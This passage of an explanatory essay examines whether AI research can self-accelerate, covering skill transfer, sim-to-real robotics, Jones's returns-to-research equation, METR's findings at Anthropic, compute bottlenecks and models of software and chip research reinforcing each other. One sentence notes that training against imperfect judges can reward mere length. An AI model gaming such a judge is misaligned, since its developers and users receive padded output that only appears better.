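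Skills don't transfer reliably even between mathematics and programming. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics helps with puzzles but often makes a model worse at coding. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models trained to choose the best of several solutions to mathematics problems also got better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper attributes the smaller gains from training on code partly to noisy software tests.

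Developers can also train a model directly on work that no program can check, instead of relying on transfer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training rewards came from rule-based checkers for code and logic, and from a reasoning model that compared its open-ended answers with a fixed reference answer. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports a writing experiment that used rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples doubled a small model's WritingBench score from 33.7 to 67.4.

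Such judges are easier to fool than a proof checker. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that the preferences of non-expert raters cannot certify expert writing, and that training against an imperfect judge can reward mere length. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8 per cent after a correction for length and formatting, so these don't explain all of its gains. These studies suggest that a field without exact checks can improve quickly at first, but that its progress depends on finding better judges.

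### From simulation to the physical world

Researchers can test transfer more directly in robotics, because they can run the same model in a simulator and on a real machine. Hickok ran this test on five control systems that had never trained on real data from the set-up. Their success rates were higher in the simulator than on the real machine, but their ranking was the same in both. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between systems, but not to predict how often the chosen one would fail.

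That result comes from one researcher and one type of arm. Hickok also cites a study with 1,115 real trials in which rankings from another simulator, SIMPLER, agreed only weakly with rankings from real robots. Simulators can also underestimate how well a model performs. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one model stacked dishes successfully in every real trial but in only 34 per cent of simulated ones.

Some skills transfer well from simulation to real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a system that learned to handle objects in simulation and succeeded in 79.2 per cent of real tests without real-world fine-tuning. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), an AI agent solved 10 of 18 robot tasks in simulation, and eight of those 10 solutions also worked on the real robot. But the *MolmoB0T* simulator covers only rigid and jointed objects, so its result is weak evidence about the harder maintenance jobs in a chip factory.

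*Physical AI* (2026) points out that when a robot is said to have learned without real data, its developers may still have used real data to set the simulator's parameters, reconstruct a scene or choose which version of a model to test.

A little real data can make simulated data much more useful. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position and tested each version 20 times on the real arm.

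| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data alone | Successes with the best mix of real and simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data. Larger experiments, which used a second simulator in place of the real world, showed that the benefit of extra simulated data eventually levels off. More data from the target environment raised this limit. Accurate physics seemed to matter more than realistic images. Perfectly realistic images made performance worse, because they no longer showed which environment the system was in, and each environment required different movements.

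Programming skill can also help a robot directly. Hickok had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol write code that planned a robot's movements and left the grasping to a specialised robot model. Together they completed 85 per cent of 60 simulated tasks, compared with 53 per cent for the robot model alone. The language model completed 35 per cent when it controlled the arm through direct commands. On a real arm, the combination succeeded in 29 of 45 trials and the robot model alone in 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

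### Will the verifiable fields pull ahead?

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects narrow superintelligence in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. Software in these fields can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers almost perfectly, without waiting for people or the physical world. Naam argues that superhuman mathematics doesn't imply superhuman judgement elsewhere, because current models need far more data than people do and still struggle to learn reliably from experience. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

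AI research may be less verifiable than this argument requires. Naam cites internal OpenAI data in which models completed only 86 per cent of tasks without help, even among research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Programming benchmarks suggest that models can work alone for much longer. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that success on checkable problems overstates what a model can do in everyday research.

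The gap could close if AI learned to get more out of each result. In the small model, a system that learns as much from one experiment as its predecessor did from ten could halve its error with the 10,000 results it already has, and save 900 days of laboratory work. A company could develop the learning algorithm for such a system entirely in software. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first, but they raise the possibility that the gains might spread if an AI system that is good only at optimising benchmarks discovers algorithms that learn from few examples and keep learning while in use.

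General research skill could help too, because a better scientist wastes fewer experiments. In Google and Molecule.one's project, better chemical judgement might have caught the two incompatible ingredients before the robots used them. But neither skill nor a better algorithm can supply information that nobody has measured, such as how well Ginkgo's mixtures work for very different proteins.

The evidence so far suggests a lead for the verifiable fields, but a smaller one than their data rates would imply. Mathematics training gave Yin and colleagues' model less than half of the available gain on AlpacaEval, but an imperfect judge was enough to produce the rest. This suggests that skills don't automatically transfer to other tasks, although those experiments used small models, and a larger one might transfer more of what it learns.

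Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same unfamiliar laboratory problem and counting how many experiments each needs to solve it. If the count fell steadily, better learning would be making up for slow data. If it stayed the same while their mathematics scores kept rising, Naam's position would look stronger.

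## How strong must the software loop be to keep accelerating?

AI research relies heavily on mathematics and programming, where models are improving fastest, so the software loop has the best chance of speeding itself up. But each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas. The loop accelerates only if better AI adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires.

### Jones's equation

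The standard model of this contest comes from the economist Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In the notation of Chan and colleagues, who apply it to AI,

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra effort achieves. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

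growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth slows down. If β is 1, for example, the same team takes twice as long over each doubling of efficiency as over the one before. To keep growth steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research effort pays for λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research:

r = λ/β

When people do the research, r can be well below 1 without stopping progress, because companies can keep hiring. Agriculture and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

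If AI does all the research, efficiency itself determines how much effort is available. Suppose efficiency doubles. If the gain makes models cheaper to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If it makes models cheaper to train, the company gets a more capable model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers. They call the assumption potentially questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

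growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce has grown, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas have become harder to find. If r is above 1, the first effect is larger and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, so full automation doesn't guarantee an explosion.

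The table shows how much depends on r. It assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency that Chan and colleagues use. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.52 times as long | 46 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 3.75 years |
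| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.54 times as long | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.16 times as long | 5 months |

### Estimates of r

The lowest and highest values of r in the table, 0.4 and 3.6, come from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central estimate is 1.2, a factor of three from either end. The range reflects their judgement of the historical evidence and isn't a statistical interval.

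In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from historical data by comparing progress in three subfields of AI with growth in the number of people publishing papers in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes values below 1.

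Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate what might follow full automation. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. They call the evidence preliminary, and the projection holds only if r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress.

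Under the same equation, efficiency would become infinite after about 19 months if the doublings kept getting shorter at this rate. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware has a maximum speed. Economists have tested such models on growth of a few per cent a year, so the later doublings would be far faster than any growth on which the equation has been checked.

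The average λ, 1.40, is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some work. The estimate may be high because compute grew along with the research population, so gains that came from chips were attributed to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high for a loop running on fixed compute.

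Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also count researchers without adjusting for their quality, though one brilliant researcher may find something that many mediocre ones would miss. Counting authors could bias r either way, because researchers in neighbouring fields also contribute.

The number of automated researchers could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. The estimate also doesn't measure r, which depends on how much progress each further doubling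 of that workforce would bring.

### A calibration for today's AI

AI does only part of the research today, so r alone can't show whether the loop is accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains its own acceleration if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If full automation makes research effort proportional to efficiency, as assumed, the product of the last two terms is 1, and the condition is again that r must exceed 1. Research effort here includes staff, experimental compute, and the compute that runs AI researchers.

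Cunningham and colleagues calculate r using an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and experimental compute have also grown about threefold a year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. In past data, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, tripling efficiency adds about 7.1 points.

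The threshold for the remaining term is therefore

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the software loop to keep accelerating, each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, continuously compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

One turn of the loop shows why this is the threshold. When efficiency triples, ECI rises by 7.1 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, research effort also triples, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. A larger increase per point would make efficiency grow at an accelerating rate.

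To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency raises research effort only 1.9-fold, and progress slows unless the company also adds people or chips.

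The 9 per cent figure is rough. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the score difference for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also consider fourfold very likely too high. The gain is self-reported, and developers in METR's early 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed. They add that research effort rises by less than people's productivity because labour is only one input to research.

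An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

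The threshold is just as uncertain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much. In the next table, research effort triples each year and only the growth in efficiency varies, based on estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Growth in efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | r | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
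| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All software | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All software | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9 per cent a point would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, because companies now spend much more on running AI researchers. If running them took 30 per cent of research spending and grew tenfold a year while everything else tripled, total effort would grow 4.3-fold. With efficiency still tripling, r would be about 0.75 and the threshold about 20 per cent. The calibration is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for ruling out self-sustaining acceleration.

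### Why Naam thinks the loop is much weaker

Naam estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With the fourfold figure, Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies that it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

The gap may come largely from how people's productivity translates into research effort. The calibration treats a fourfold gain in productivity as a fourfold rise in effort. Naam stresses how much of the productivity gain doesn't become research effort. At OpenAI, researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person and engineers shipped about seven times as much code, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each as their 2025 average.

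The same formula works with other assumptions about this step. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches its share of the cost, making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the observed uplift implies a smaller rise. Redwood Research's guess that a fivefold uplift would be enough to double the pace implies a larger one. The table assumes that the pace of progress rises in proportion to effort.

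| How a fourfold productivity gain affects research | Rise in effort over 16 points | Per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort rises equally | 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.8-fold | 4% | 4 times |
| Labour counts for a third | 1.6-fold | 3% | 5 times |
| Anthropic's estimate | 1.3-fold | 2% | 9 times |

The last two rows roughly span Naam's range. His own model may reach it differently, but he quotes Anthropic's estimate to support his case, and in his later essay he attributes the loop's weakness to diminishing returns at every step. The loop falls short on current evidence in both calculations. A shortfall of 1.8 could disappear quickly, but if Naam is right, a few better models probably won't close the gap.

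### New evidence from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

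If that share is right, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the speed-up that Redwood Research's guess implies for a fourfold productivity gain, and well above the 1.3 times implied by Anthropic's earlier estimate. The speed-up also surprised some specialists. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

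The finding is good evidence that the software loop speeds up progress at one company, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain the acceleration by itself, because Anthropic was still adding chips, which aren't used only for training. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who argue that even faster growth in spending on compute seems to be driving Anthropic's gains. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

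Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The calibration happens to require almost exactly a twelvefold rise in effort over 16 ECI points. But the internal model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would raise the requirement, and METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence.

### Experimental compute

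AI can supply a lot of research labour on existing chips, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models. If researchers have to wait for a share of that compute to test their ideas, adding more researchers soon helps little.

A simple formula shows how severe this could be. Let L be research labour and X experimental compute, both starting at 1:

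effort = 2 / (1/L + 1/X)

If AI multiplies labour (L) by 100 and compute (X) stays the same, effort rises by a factor of only 1.98. With a formula that lets labour replace compute more easily, effort = √(L × X), it rises tenfold. So an automated workforce could have a modest or a dramatic effect, depending on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

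More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit. If an improvement halves the compute needed for a given experiment, it also lets the company train a model with twice the effective compute on the same chips. An experiment that has to scale with the model then needs as much compute as before.

The best reply is that many experiments may not have to grow with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better AI might improve these predictions, choose experiments more carefully or find improvements by reasoning alone. This would help most with changes that work similarly at every model size. Researchers who rely on small experiments may discard ideas that work only in very large models, or adopt ideas that work only in small ones.

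### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even with unlimited experiments, a fixed stock of chips could limit the benefit of new algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues show how far this dependence on scale could go with an extreme case, in which T is training compute:

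capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the company doesn't have enough compute to use the better algorithms. An automated workforce could keep making discoveries after its models stopped improving.

But past algorithms may have favoured large scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods suited to small training runs, and researchers without a large cluster couldn't have tested methods that need one. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for ways to get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute.

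That reply makes the bottleneck less certain but doesn't justify returning to the old estimates of r, which come from a search supported by growing compute. Nobody knows how productive a search for small-scale improvements would be if the whole industry took part. The 1.5-fold figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because it measures how small models fared while researchers were mostly trying to improve large ones.

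### Tasks that resist automation

If people still have to do 10 per cent of the original work, research can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the rest. To make it 20 times as fast, AI has to reduce the human share to 5 per cent. Acceleration therefore depends on both the current size of that share and how fast it shrinks. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) show in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks.

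OpenAI's records show little sign of such a rapid change. Naam notes that the length of research task OpenAI's models could complete without help 80 per cent of the time was about the same in July 2026 as over the first seven months of the year. This comparison may understate progress, since researchers probably give better agents harder work. METR's finding at Anthropic shows that AI can speed up research considerably while people remain in charge.

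More agents may not help with the hardest problems. METR tested this with NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found cheap improvements at first, but gained almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents seem to have run out of ideas that were easy for them to find.

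The NanoGPT result comes from a single run of one system, but it fits a wider pattern. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that working in parallel helps agents finish sooner but does much less to help them solve harder problems. Estimates of r based on human researchers may not apply to millions of copies of one model that share the same blind spots.

A more capable model may reach ideas that its predecessor couldn't, which is how the loop is supposed to work. But the NanoGPT test doesn't show how far the plateau moves with each new model. If the plateau moved only a little, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work until people or a different kind of AI found a new approach.

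### Growth spurts

The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Because AI helps most with the parts of model training that are easy to check, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end when those parts have little room left for improvement.

Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement saves only 4.5 more. The total can never fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double, even if AI's work on the second process keeps accelerating.

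A single component can also have little room to improve. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Large early gains in such components are therefore poor evidence of how long the loop can continue.

A spurt could still continue if AI learned to improve the first process before the gains from the second ran out. Some components can be improved much further than kernels, and researchers have improved a few of them by several orders of magnitude. Even a short spurt could matter if it produced a model that could do the work its predecessor couldn't. The loop must eventually slow down because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away they are.

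### What laboratories could measure

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times. Outsiders can't examine the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Better public data could replace many of the assumptions in the calculations above. The table is based mainly on requests by Cunningham and colleagues.

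| Unknown | What a laboratory could publish | A result that would point to a stronger loop |
|---|---|---|
| The value of r | Training compute of models since 2024, and yearly research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Efficiency grows faster than research effort |
| How much a better model helps | A trial that randomly gives researchers older or newer models | Each ECI point adds more effort than the threshold |
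| Whether labour can replace experimental compute | Results from teams with randomly assigned amounts of each | Extra labour helps almost as much when compute is fixed |
| Dependence on scale | The efficiency of the same algorithms at several model sizes | Small models gain as much as large ones |
| Tasks that resist automation | The share of technical advances that AI produces, and its success on real training problems | AI's share keeps rising on the hardest work |
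| Growth spurts | Which parts of training AI has improved, and by how much | Gains spread beyond parts that are easy to check |

The most obvious gap is spending on running AI researchers, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public data. Total research spending would also need adjusting for prices. Compute gets cheaper while salaries rise, so a company's research effort may grow much faster than its budget.

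Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey as a cheaper alternative to randomly assigning compute to research teams. A company could ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose the answers were 1.33, 1.33 and 2. The separate gains multiply to about 1.8, less than the gain of 2 from doubling both. Labour and compute would then each be less useful without more of the other, and a surge in AI labour alone would soon lose its effect. If the separate gains multiplied to more than 2, labour could replace compute fairly well.

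Companies have a reason to keep some of these results secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's report appeared shortly before the company's planned stock-market debut, which made independent checks more important. Publishing spending shares and survey averages would reveal much less about a company's methods than describing its latest algorithms, but it would still narrow the plausible range for the loop's strength.

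## Do the loops strengthen one another?

Software research needs chips for its experiments, and improved software makes AI better at helping to design chips. Two loops that would each slow down alone can therefore accelerate together if each supplies enough of what the other lacks.

Human population and farming methods strengthened each other in a similar way. A growing population eventually runs short of good land if farming methods never change, and new methods get harder to find if the number of people stays the same. But as the population grew, people found better methods, which fed more people. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 to 6.4 billion.

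The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 with linked equations in which population and productivity both approach infinity at a finite date. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that ideas in such models needn't bring increasing returns by themselves, because a second quantity, such as population, grows as ideas accumulate. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s as people have had fewer children, so even a loop that accelerates for centuries can stop.

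### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to an economy with several research sectors, including AI software and computing hardware. Research improves the technology in each sector, but ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation. AI does some of the tasks in every sector, including the production of ordinary goods. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of AI labour, so an advance in either sector can speed up research in the other.

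Without automation, the model has one feedback loop, in which higher output leaves more to invest in machines, which then raise output. This loop can't accelerate because each additional machine adds less than the one before. Automation adds a technological loop, which connects the research sectors, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and more research. Davidson's earlier model, which Open Philanthropy published, already combined software research, hardware research and rising spending on training. The new paper derives a general condition for any number of sectors.

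Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In terms of money, each dollar the economy spends on running AI has to eventually return more than a dollar of output, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues' summary of the paper.

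Cunningham and colleagues state the same condition with a matrix, a table of numbers that shows how strongly each technology affects the progress of every other. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix must exceed 1.

### An example with two sectors

Suppose the economy has only two research sectors, software and chips. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any measurement.

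| | If software is 1% better | If chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves faster by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Chips improve faster by | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The table gives speeds in absolute terms, such as units of efficiency per year. A technology at level 100 that gains 10 units a year is growing by 10 per cent a year. Once it reaches level 200, it must gain more than 20 units a year for its percentage growth to rise. Percentage growth therefore rises only if a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the speed of progress by more than 1 per cent.

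Neither sector can sustain its percentage growth rate alone. If software doubles while chips stay the same, software progress becomes 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast in absolute terms, but because software is now twice as good, its percentage growth rate falls by 13 per cent. The same calculation for chips gives a fall of 19 per cent.

Now let both improve. If software gets 1 per cent better and chips get 0.85 per cent better, software progress speeds up by 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.85, or about 1.05 per cent. Chip progress speeds up by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.9 per cent. Both speeds have risen by about 1.05 times as much as the technologies themselves. This common multiple is the largest eigenvalue, x, and it is the larger solution of

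(0.8 − x)(0.7 − x) − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0

The solutions are about 1.05 and 0.45. Since the larger one exceeds 1, the two sectors accelerate together.

When two sectors each fall short of the threshold of 1 on their own, a shortcut gives the same answer. They accelerate together if the product of their effects on each other is greater than the product of their shortfalls. Software's effect on itself is 0.2 below the threshold, and chips' effect on themselves is 0.3 below. The product of their effects on each other (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is greater than the product of the shortfalls (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06), so the two sectors accelerate together. If either sector had no effect on the other, the first product would be zero, so each has to help the other. Today, chips clearly help AI software research, but the published examples of AI helping chip design, such as the circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified, are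 still small.

The next table keeps the self-effects at 0.8 and 0.7 and changes only each sector's effect on the other. The last column assumes that software's first doubling takes a year and that the two sectors are already speeding up in step.

| Effect of each sector on the other | Largest eigenvalue | Time until the equations give infinite growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Never |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | Never |
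| 0.25 | 1.005 | About 320 years |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | About 29 years |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | About 7 years |

For decades, an economy just above the threshold would look almost the same as one just below it. With effects of 0.3, each doubling of software takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that in their full model, growth close to the threshold may take many decades to explode.

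### A singularity within six years

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. Their model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning the date at which its equations give infinite output. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit the model omits would apply first.

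Automating 5 per cent of the other sectors can matter so much because the software loop may already be close to the threshold, and because some of the other tasks are in hardware research. In the model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, including software, 13 per cent would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would only double the economy's steady growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold.

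These results depend heavily on how the model combines the work of people and AI. It uses a Cobb–Douglas formula, which for an AI share of 5 per cent is

output = (AI labour)^0.05 × (human labour)^0.95

Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, output doubles if AI labour grows a million-fold and human labour stays the same. If AI's tasks instead took 5 per cent of the time and people had to do the rest afterwards, even infinitely fast AI would raise output by only about 5 per cent. The formula rules out this kind of bottleneck.

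Davidson and colleagues believe that such bottlenecks are important. As the stock of AI workers grows, each further increase in AI labour becomes less useful and growth trails off, an effect they call endogenous dampening. Automation can offset this if it is fast enough and keeps spreading, but holding it at 5 per cent outside software would not be enough. The six-year result leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better evidence that the loops can reinforce each other than of when an explosion might happen.

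Ord has a separate objection to the formula these models usually use, which makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of the level of technology, A. With that formula, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. But if the speed were proportional to A × log A, growth would outpace every exponential and still never become infinite. As A grows from 1,000 to a million, the ratio of A × log A to A only doubles, so past data could hardly distinguish this formula from a power slightly above 1. The date of a singularity therefore depends on a choice of formula that the data can't settle.

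The simulation also relies on past returns to research, with estimates for hardware that come from the history of the semiconductor industry.

### Returns to chip research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of that history, found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This seems at first to count against a chip technology loop.

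In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measured this by dividing the total research spending of more than 30 semiconductor firms and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose by an average of 6.8 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. Transistor density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, doubling about every two years. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have come to grow 18 times as fast.

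Forethought nevertheless estimate from Davidson's earlier framework that chip technology has recently doubled about five times for every doubling of research inputs. The figures of Bloom and colleagues imply almost the same return:

r = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5.1

Over 43 years, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Even with the most conservative measure of research effort, which rose eightfold, r would be about 7.

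Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a fixed number of researchers can keep improving chips at the same percentage rate, and the answer is clearly no. The chip technology loop requires only that each doubling of research effort produces more than one doubling of chip technology. In Jones's equation, an r of 5 with λ at 1 means β is 0.2, so ideas get harder to find, but slowly compared with the gains they bring. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor density, as it might when AI running on those chips does the research, it would have risen by a factor of more than two million instead of 18.

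But the historical return could be too high for this purpose. Bloom and colleagues list spillovers from research in other sectors as a possible source of error. If such research helped, the semiconductor industry's own effort produced only part of the progress. Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of how much useful AI computation a chip can do.

Forethought assume human thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to hardware research, which reduces r from 5 to about 3. They then double it to about 6, because better chips let a company train more capable models as well as run more of them. They reduce it to about 4 because researchers find the easiest ideas first. They reduce it further, by an unspecified amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They conclude that r is still likely to be comfortably above 1.

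Most of these adjustments are guesses, and the first depends on an assumption much like the one behind the six-year result. Multiplying by 60 per cent implies that more thinking keeps helping even if other inputs, such as test equipment and trial production, don't grow. If chip researchers had to wait for equipment or trial runs, the return to AI labour could fall well below 3. There is strong evidence that chip research has produced large gains in the past, but much weaker evidence about what a surge in automated thinking would achieve with today's laboratories and factories.

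### Adding the loops together

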